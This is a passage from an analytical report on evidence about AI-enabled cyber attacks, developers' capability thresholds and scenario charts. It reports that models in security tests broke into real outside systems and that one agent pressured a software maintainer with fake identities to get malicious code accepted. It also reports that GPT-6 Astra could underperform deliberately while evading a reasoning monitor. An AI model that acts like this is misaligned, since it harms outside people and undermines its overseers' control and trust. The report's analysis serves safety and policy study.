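The large effect seems at odds with RAND's results, but RAND's participants used chatbots and had to do much of the work themselves, while the agent in Yu and colleagues' trial could run commands and react to the results. Yu and colleagues also chose a model that rarely refused, and they gave credit for partial progress. The better tool probably explains much of the difference, though neither trial can show how much.

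Other studies from 2026 fill little of the gap. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) is based on a single novice, and *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses 2,299 chat messages to study how players worked with an AI assistant during a live contest. None of the three trials used the GPT-6 models that broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network.

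The shortage matters because a forecast of AI-enabled crime needs an estimate of uplift, including how many more people could carry out an attack. Trials also take months, during which the tools change. Comparisons with people working without AI are becoming less realistic too. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience and found that 95% had used AI tools for it in the previous year. Trials could instead compare older AI tools with newer ones to measure what each new generation adds for attackers who already use AI.

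### The espionage campaign of autumn 2025

The best-known record of attackers using an agent is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the summary in SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government bodies, and the AI did 80 to 90% of the intrusion work.

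People set the strategy, and a person directed the final removal of data. The AI did most of the work in between, including exploring networks and deciding what to examine next. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis written for Anthropic, reports that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

The figure of 80 to 90% is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted as work. If it is a share of working hours, the same staff could run five to ten times as many intrusions. If it is a share of individual commands, the gain could be much smaller, because a single human decision about which organisation to attack may take more effort than hundreds of routine commands. Even if AI did most of the work, the attackers might have succeeded without it.

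Several security researchers were sceptical. Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, according to CyberScoop, a security news site. Indicators of compromise are traces, such as addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Without these traces, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them too, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

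Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data during the attack, in a passage quoted in Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*. The attackers would have had to check Claude's results, which must have used up some of the time they saved.

Beaumont's point about familiar techniques is compatible with Anthropic's account. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques in the campaign, about the same number as each of dozens of attackers they rated as medium risk had used. They argue that the campaign was unusual in how the group had AI link the techniques together. Anthropic was well placed to see what its own model did, so its general description deserves some weight. The percentage and the attribution warrant less confidence because outsiders had little evidence to check them against.

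### Misuse across the attack chain

Guru and colleagues also analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 observed actions to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The accounts used Claude at every stage of an attack, but mostly in the early stages. About two thirds used it to develop malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

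The researchers gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent and skill, up to 35 for how much the model and interface could help with the requested harm, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage. The 54 accounts that had used Claude to move through networks averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The score correlated only weakly with the attackers' technical skill (0.28 after the researchers removed skill from the score).

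The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues link this to more attackers asking for help with live operations, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The scoring could also have contributed, since it includes points for the model's ability to help, and a stronger model might raise the score for the same request.

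The sample is also limited to accounts that Anthropic had caught and for which it had enough detail to classify the activity. Careful attackers may be missing, and the sample excludes anyone who used another company's model or ran one on their own computer. The rise from 33% to 56% is reasonable evidence of a change among the Claude users Anthropic caught, but it does not measure the change among all attackers.

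### Patches and attacks in 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months. Software makers then began issuing patches at record rates, presumably in part because AI was finding more flaws. In August, THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that AI was making attacks faster and more numerous but not replacing the methods defenders already faced.

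On 22 September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patching. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the same review, the NCSC expected AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

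Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had described attacks that used agent software originally built for authorised security testing. Attackers combined this software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. One such tool was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

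The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. It still described an "uplift in capability", because the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people and cost little to run. In Rodriguez and colleagues' terms, this uplift mostly helps attackers carry out more attacks at their existing skill level. The NCSC also said that the tools were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future ones might not be.

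The statements of 3 and 24 November can both be true, because the first concerned the exploitation of vulnerabilities in general and the second concerned attacks that used AI. For example, if criminals carried out 1,000 attacks a month and the number using AI rose from 50 to 200, AI-assisted attacks would quadruple while the total stayed the same. The later statement also drew on three more weeks of reports. The NCSC's announcement gave no count of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear.

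The number of patches is also a poor measure of the number of attacks. It rises when people or AI systems find flaws and report them to the software's maker, which is mostly defensive work. Flaws can still be exploited after a patch is released, and the NCSC noted that even state-linked hackers often did this.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, according to Binance's investigation.

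The AI tool involved in the Binance theft belonged to Binance, although the theft could be listed as an AI-enabled attack. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the company's tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft is mainly evidence that companies create new weaknesses when they deploy AI tools, and it adds little to what is known about models' offensive capability.

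Estimating AI's contribution requires knowing whether the hackers could have reached the money without the tool, and how much longer that would have taken. Groups attributed to North Korea were stealing cryptocurrency before capable AI agents existed, so they could plausibly have done it without AI. Attributing all $6.3 billion in damage to AI would therefore greatly overstate its effect, but its contribution shouldn't be counted as zero, because the hackers evidently found the tool useful.

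### Gaps in the attack record

An AI-assisted attack is recorded only if somebody notices it and an investigator recognises that AI was used, and changes in either can affect the trend. Suppose that attackers use AI in 200 attacks every month. If investigators recognise it in 10% of them at first and in 30% after learning what the tools' activity looks like, the recorded number rises from 20 to 60 with no change in attacks. Noisy tools are easier to recognise, so this could explain some of the NCSC's marked rise. A quiet attack by a skilled group might never be recorded.

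As more attackers move to open-weight models, which developers cannot monitor, AI companies' reports will cover a smaller share of misuse. A fall in the number of banned accounts could then mean either that safeguards are working or that attackers have switched to other models.

Much of the public evidence also comes from organisations with something to gain or lose. A company can use a dramatic report to advertise its model's power and how closely it monitors the model, but a frank report can invite regulation or lawsuits. Victims often prefer to say little. These interests can bias the evidence in different directions, so there is no simple correction. Publishing indicators of compromise would help, because other organisations could then check a claim against their own records.

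The hardest problem with using records of real attacks is the lack of a comparison group. Investigators can see what an attacker did with AI, but not what the same attacker would have done without it. They could compare groups that adopted AI early with similar groups that adopted it late, but they would have to identify both and allow for differences in skill and targets. Randomised trials solve this problem, but they rely on volunteers and artificial networks.

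### Test incidents that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had gained access to real systems during security tests. According to Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026), OpenAI said on 27 July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been attempting ExploitGym, the benchmark of real software flaws, in a research environment meant to be isolated. They reached the internet and identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the test.

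Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google reported similar incidents, and Google's involved three companies.

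These incidents partly address the objection that models succeed only against networks built for them, because nobody had planted weaknesses in these systems for the models to find. But Martin reported in September that in most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The incidents are therefore good evidence that models can break into poorly protected real systems, but weak evidence that they can defeat strong defences. The published accounts also focus on the runs in which something went wrong, so it is hard to estimate how often a model would succeed.

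AISI's own incident is an exception, because the institute published the number of runs. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had been running seven models on one challenge, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

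Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5. That is 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with one of Sol's 35. These rates should not be applied to other settings. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended limits, although agents also exceeded those limits in some correctly configured runs.

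The attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. A human maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI's simulated networks had no people who could respond this way. AISI said that several attempts had come close to succeeding, so the outcome is only modest reassurance about human defences.

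The activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Since a specialist institute missed this for three days in its own tests, ordinary companies are likely to miss some attacks for longer. CyberScoop points out that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of their test environment. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

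AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. The institute said on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its evaluations that week. It had tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed the tests and their environments. The NCSC supported the work. Three weeks later AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on the software project.

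The new controls make the tests safer but may make them less realistic, since a real attacker can look things up and download tools. AISI had allowed internet access for that reason. A model tested offline may score lower than it would have with internet access, so comparisons of scores from before and after the pause need to account for the change.

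## Capability thresholds set by AI developers

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which an AI developer plans to add safeguards. Trials with human users take months, and real attacks can be recorded only after they happen, so developers mostly rely on tests they run before release to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and published much of its evidence. The tests support most of OpenAI's definition of "Critical" but cover fewer targets than the wording implies.

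### How a threshold works

A company sets a threshold by describing an ability that would make severe harm much more likely, such as breaking into well-protected systems without human help. It can't check for this ability by having a model attack a real power company, so it chooses substitute tests. Staff then judge from the results whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, or if they can't tell, the company applies the safeguards it planned for that threshold. These might be stronger refusals, limits on who can use the model, or tighter protection of the files that contain it.

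The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares several ways to set a threshold. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. A company can use the amount of computing power spent on training, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of risk. It can set a limit on risk, as a probability or an amount of harm, but these are hard to estimate. It can describe an attack scenario and judge how much a model would contribute to it. Most companies instead define the threshold as a capability, which tracks risk better than computing power does and is easier to measure than risk.

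The forum found that its members' cyber thresholds mostly concern uplift, when a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and autonomy, when a model carries out a complete attack by itself.

A single test rarely shows whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the forum advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence. It lists five abilities to check: planning an attack, finding a new zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and autonomously attacking a hardened target. A hardened target has added protections that make its flaws harder to find or exploit. The forum acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of results should count as crossing a threshold.

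### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI first published its thresholds in December 2023, in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", in the wording that the Frontier Model Forum recorded in January 2026. It can do this by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in a real operation. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026.

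A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. One concerns zero-days and has several parts:

- The model must find such flaws and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels". The most natural reading is that this includes the most damaging kinds, so a model that found only minor flaws would not qualify.
- It must be able to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". One success against one product would not be enough, and neither would any number of successes against neglected software.
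- It must do so without human intervention. If an expert had to point the model to a promising piece of code, the result would not count.

Under the alternative condition, the model must devise a novel strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. It does not need a zero-day, since it could combine ordinary weaknesses in a new way.

OpenAI's High and Critical levels are similar in that a model can reach either by automating a complete attack. Critical also requires a novel strategy, and its targets must be "hardened" rather than only "reasonably hardened", as for High. OpenAI's published definitions do not explain how to tell a hardened target from a reasonably hardened one.

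The levels describe what a model can do, regardless of which requests it refuses. In August 2026, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI rated it High, the same level as the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, although Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work and Sol to 1.5%.

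### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal test results and on expert assessments. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, encrypted the model's files, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

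These steps came before any outside user had access because the Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards during development. A model this capable could cause harm inside the company if it acted without permission. In a recent example, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back one large training run until 28 August.

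On 1 September OpenAI changed its position from being unable to rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold to believing that it did. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. The framework allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model once its leadership judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI planned those safeguards around three disasters: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack that disrupts industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it considered whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time or money needed by attackers, both small groups and well-funded ones.

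The public version of Astra refuses most requests for offensive work. OpenAI planned to open the model's advanced security abilities first to a small group of testers. Vetted organisations and individuals would then get fuller access through Daybreak Blue, a programme that already gave defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed several kinds of security task with and without this access.

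| Kind of request | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised attack testing | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work. OpenAI also tested the model against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Four outside firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found some jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and the company then added protections against them. These results are encouraging, but attackers can search for much longer than the testers did.

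### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI did not state which of the two conditions Astra had met. Its short public description of the rating resembles the zero-day condition but is looser, because it refers to "many well-protected systems" without the word "critical" and does not mention severity.

The evidence is strongest for zero-day exploits. Astra found flaws on its own in OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests and built working attacks from them, and Irregular reported further zero-days. The most serious flaw in the two sets of tests let a web page run commands on the user's computer, and one of the mildest let a phone app change text messages that it had permission only to read. This range is about as wide as "all severity levels" could reasonably require.

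There is much less evidence for "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described successes against two hardened products. Astra also broke ten more pieces of software in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench test, but OpenAI says its own security does not depend on them, so they are weak examples of critical systems. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven challenges in its hardest category.

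By the Wilson method, no successes in seven attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. OpenAI also treats its test results as lower bounds. Irregular's zeros therefore don't prove that Astra is unable to break such targets. The public evidence on "many" consists of two successes that OpenAI reported and Irregular's lack of any against the best-defended products. OpenAI may have further results that it has not published, or it may have reasonably inferred that a model able to break a modern browser and operating system could break many similar products.

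Astra worked almost without human intervention, since OpenAI's experts could not steer its research. But they told it to adapt its browser attack to the official release, which a strict reader could count as intervention. Astra also had the source code of both products, which an attacker would not have for many commercial systems.

The evidence in September only suggested that Astra could carry out a complete attack from a high-level goal. Astra had done well on Irregular's long scenarios, but that result does not establish that the targets were hardened or the strategies new. Better evidence came in December with Astra's perfect record on AISI's Zero Energy network. That result still falls somewhat short of a complete attack on a hardened organisation, because the network had no human defenders and the model started with some internal access.

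The rating looks right if the definition is read moderately generously, but OpenAI had not published enough in September to show that either condition was met on a strict reading.

### Thresholds at other companies

Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold, called Cyber uplift level 1. The 17 April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places a model at this level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The definition does not specify a type of attacker or give a number, but a footnote says the additional harm is relative to a world without generative AI.

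In its assessment of an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explained how it measures the help a model gives attackers. It studied examples of high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step, and considered how much AI could reduce those costs. Costs matter more directly to an attacker than benchmark scores do, but the result depends heavily on the experts' estimates.

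Meta defines its thresholds by scenario and does not specify the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum recorded Meta's thresholds in January 2026. A model reaches Cyber 1 if it can automatically break into a company-sized network that follows good security practice, such as installing every patch and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It reaches Cyber 2 if it can automatically find critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software and exploit them reliably before defenders can find and patch them. Cyber 3 covers large-scale fraud.

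Whether a model reaches Cyber 2 therefore depends partly on how fast defenders work. If defenders use similar models to find and patch the same flaws first, a model could get better at finding flaws without reaching the threshold. This makes the threshold more relevant to real harm than a simple test of skill, but harder to measure, because testing the model alone cannot show how quickly others will patch.

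Amazon's threshold, also as recorded in January, is the most specific about the attacker, who is a moderately skilled person with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security. A model reaches the threshold if it gives that person "material uplift" in discovering valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. Amazon measures the uplift against other publicly available research and tools.

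Whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose 5% of moderately skilled attackers succeed without AI, 30% succeed with a model that anyone can already download, and 35% succeed with a new model. Under Google DeepMind's definition, the new model's uplift is 30 percentage points. Under Amazon's, it is 5 points if "publicly available tools" include the downloadable model. A threshold with a baseline like Amazon's becomes harder to reach as open-weight models improve. Google DeepMind makes a similar comparison later, when it decides whether a release is acceptable. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

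Anthropic's main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer has a threshold for cyberattacks. In January the Frontier Model Forum still listed one, for models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, and Anthropic rewrote the policy in February. The version that took effect on 8 July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It is meant for the most extreme risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems.

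Anthropic still assesses offensive cyber risk, but under a document separate from its main policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It published the framework, which sorts models into tiers, to comply with a California law. The main policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, even though Anthropic's Claude Mythos models have been among the strongest at hacking.

| Threshold | Attacker | What the model must do | Comparison |
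|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | None named | Exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems, or carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, by itself | None |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | None named | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | A world without generative AI |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | None named | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically | None |
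| Meta, Cyber 2 | None named | Find and exploit critical zero-days in well-secured popular software automatically | The speed of defenders |
| Amazon | Moderately skilled person | Give material help with finding and exploiting valuable new flaws | Public research and tools |

These rules change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so the January wording of Meta's and Amazon's policies may already be out of date.

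Most of the thresholds barely cover highly skilled attackers, such as state intelligence services. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these groups may gain less from AI but could do the most harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, because its Critical level includes models that help a well-resourced expert devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets. The forum also asks whether a small benefit to thousands of novices should count the same as a large benefit to one group, and none of its members' definitions settles this. Most of these thresholds would probably miss the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026, because it came from cheap tools that gave a typical attacker no new capability.

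### Vague definitions and inadequate tests

Words such as "many", "hardened", "material" and "severe" leave a lot to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that companies have no shared meaning for "significant" uplift and only limited agreement on what good security practice is. Two companies could therefore rate identical test results differently without breaking their own rules.

Some vagueness in these thresholds is hard to avoid. If OpenAI had defined Critical in 2023 as a score of 80% on a particular benchmark, that benchmark might well be useless by now. The two automated tests that OpenAI used for the High level have saturated, so they cannot show how close a model is to Critical. ExploitBench had the same problem once Astra got a perfect score on it.

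A company can still commit to specific numbers shortly before it tests a model. OpenAI does this for biology. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, it treats a score of 31%, roughly that of an expert at the 80th percentile, as a sign that a model may have reached High. Its system card for Astra reports results on the cyber tests but gives no equivalent numbers, so readers cannot tell what result would have kept the model at High.

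As automated tests saturate, companies rely more on experts who test a model on real products. These assessments are more realistic and provide the most important evidence, but they are also the hardest to check, because there are few of them and outsiders cannot repeat them while the company withholds the product names.

A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when instructed to. In one experiment, testers told it to lower its score on questions about dangerous knowledge and to conceal that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning detected this on less than 11% of the questions where Astra deliberately underperformed, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not report that Astra had done this in its cyber tests. Hidden capability would not undermine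 the Critical rating, since a model cannot fake a working exploit. It matters more when a company wants to conclude that a future model is below a threshold.

The developers also judge their own models. OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, advised by an internal group and using a report that is public only in summary. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an internal governance body and acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary on the framework's April version, welcomes some of the changes but criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on the risks the company's main policy covers.

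A company that judges its own model has reasons to rate it too high or too low. A high rating can delay a product and annoy customers, but it also advertises the model's power. Outside testing only partly solves this problem. OpenAI published Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets even though it gives some reason to doubt the rating, which is a good sign, but OpenAI still decided how much weight to give the finding.

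Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that large developers be required to test their models for cyber and other catastrophic risks, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. In its own policy, the company separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This concern applies strongly to hacking, because open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by only about four to seven months.

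### The case for rating early

Companies can answer many of these criticisms by pointing out that thresholds are meant to be cautious. Safeguards take weeks or months to build, and a company that waits for proof may have to build them after the model is in use. OpenAI compared its August announcement with what it did in June 2025, when it strengthened its biology safeguards as its models approached the High level.

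Suppose that unnecessary safeguards do one unit of harm, through delays and refused work, that lacking necessary safeguards does 20, and that safeguards work fully. A company should then add them whenever it thinks the chance that the model needs them is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. With a threshold that low, "cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for action, and insisting on proof would be reckless. Real safeguards work only partly, which raises the threshold, but a larger potential disaster lowers it.

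Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level so that a warning comes before the next full assessment is due. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a site that tracks changes in company documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. Google DeepMind may respond to an alert by adding safeguards. It may also move the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Moving the threshold can be reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but the early warning loses much of its value if outsiders don't know why the company moved the threshold.

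Caution is a good defence of OpenAI's conduct in August but a weaker one of the September rating, because by then OpenAI said it believed Astra met the definition. Still, fully proving "many" would be impractical. Testers would have to break into one hardened product after another, each attempt could take a day or more, and they would have to keep every successful attack secret until the maker had fixed the flaw. Two successes against such hardened products justified the safeguards, even if they did not satisfy the wording of the definition.

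Early ratings have a downside, and much of it falls on defenders. Security staff often need to build a harmless working exploit to find out whether a flaw is urgent, and with standard access Astra completed only 2.4% of such requests. OpenAI expected its safeguards at launch to obstruct more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted. Daybreak Blue removes most of that obstacle for people who have access. A small organisation that has not been vetted must work without it, while attackers can use an open-weight model that refuses far less.

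## How scenario charts are built and read

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when their own models need safeguards. Network defenders need to know more broadly which attacks AI makes practical, for which attackers, and by when. Analysts have drawn four main kinds of scenario chart to show this. The first shows how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and the second shows how much each type of attacker gains. The third puts attack scenarios on a timeline, and the fourth plots a model's rising capability against a line marking what a scenario would require. Since 2022, forecasts that gave dates have mostly been right about how AI would be used, but they tended to place autonomous attacks later than models became able to carry them out.

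### Attack stages and their costs

In February 2024 DFRLab summarised its study in a table that rated how much generative AI helped with each phase of an attack. The ratings are now out of date. DFRLab had seen no sign that models were better than existing tools at finding vulnerabilities, but in 2026 GPT-6 Astra found zero-days by itself. A table of this kind also doesn't show how much each phase matters to the whole attack.

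To deal with this problem, Rodriguez and colleagues designed their 2025 heatmap around cost. They compare their method to measuring inflation, which economists do by repeatedly pricing a basket of goods. Their basket contains types of attack, such as phishing and denial of service (flooding a service until it stops working). They chose attacks that were frequent, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. To find the expensive stages of these attacks, they used records of past breaches from the security firm Mandiant and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical cases. They aimed their tests at those expensive stages. Such tests can measure a model's speed compared with a person's, its success rate, the expertise its user needs, and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets.

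Removing a given percentage of the work saves more time in a longer stage of an attack. For example, a hypothetical attack takes 100 days of skilled work: 5 to research the target, 60 to find and exploit a flaw, and 35 to move through the network and steal the data. A model that removes 80% of the research saves 4 days, while one that removes 50% of the exploit work saves 30. A chart shaded by percentage would show the research cell as darker, even though the saving on exploit work is more than seven times as large.

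The cost estimates are the weak point, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they are subjective and depend on context. The cost of a stage also varies with the attacker. An intelligence agency may already have a zero-day that would take a criminal group months to find. The heatmap's rows are types of attack, so each cell has to cover both kinds of attacker.

### Attackers and what they gain

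The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024) divides attackers into three groups. Its main table forecasts how much AI would help each group over the two years from January 2024.

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
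| Social engineering and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Removing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

In the NCSC's key to this table, "uplift" is a higher rating than "moderate uplift". The ratings describe improvement rather than final ability. Less-skilled attackers have the highest rating for social engineering because they started from a low base, and a state agency with a lower rating could still be much better at it.

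The cell for highly capable states building malware and exploits gives the probability of uplift, while the other cells give the amount. The NCSC thought AI could produce malware that evades security filters only if it was trained on good examples, and that some states might have large enough collections of them. This explains why the cell gives a probability, but it still doesn't show how large any uplift would be.

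The table's middle group is very broad. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is more exact and defines five levels of attacker by their money, time and staff. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, uses the same levels. AI 2027 is a scenario about a race between fictional American and Chinese AI companies.

| Level | Typical attacker | Budget up to | Time | Staff and resources |
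|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist, or untargeted mass attacks | $1,000 | Several days | No existing infrastructure |
| 2 | Professional hacker or capable group, on a low-priority attack | $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal infrastructure |
| 3 | Leading criminal group, industrial spies or a disgruntled insider | $1 million | Several months | About 10 experienced professionals |
| 4 | State-sponsored group or intelligence agency, on a standard operation | $10 million | A year | About 100 people |
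| 5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 people |

Each attacker level has a matching security level, so an organisation at security level 3 can reliably defend itself against a level 3 attacker. Dean made this more precise for the theft of an AI model's files by requiring that the organisation have a 95% chance of stopping an attempt that lasts up to two months.

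In RAND's levels, money, time and skill rise together, but AI weakens that link. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Five such runs would fit within a level 1 attacker's budget and time. This does not mean hobbyists could do the same, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards and the model started with some internal access. But if a chart places an attack at level 3 because it used to take ten professionals several months, that placement should be rechecked whenever a much better model appears.

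### What "realistic" can mean

An analyst might call a scenario realistic because a model has carried it out in a test, because a particular attacker has the means to do it, because investigators have seen it happen, or because its estimated probability is above a stated level. A scenario can meet one of these standards and fail another.

One example scenario is an AI agent that breaks into a company network and takes it over with nobody directing it. Tests come close to showing this, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. It is less clear whether a criminal could do the same. OpenAI restricts Astra, but anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which completed an attack on a small protected network in three of ten attempts. The best-known real-world case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which people still set the strategy. The NCSC's *Impact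 of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027.

The NCSC uses "unlikely" to mean a range of probabilities. It takes the range from a scale by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets standards for British intelligence analysts. The ranges on the scale are approximate.

| Phrase | Probability |
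|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
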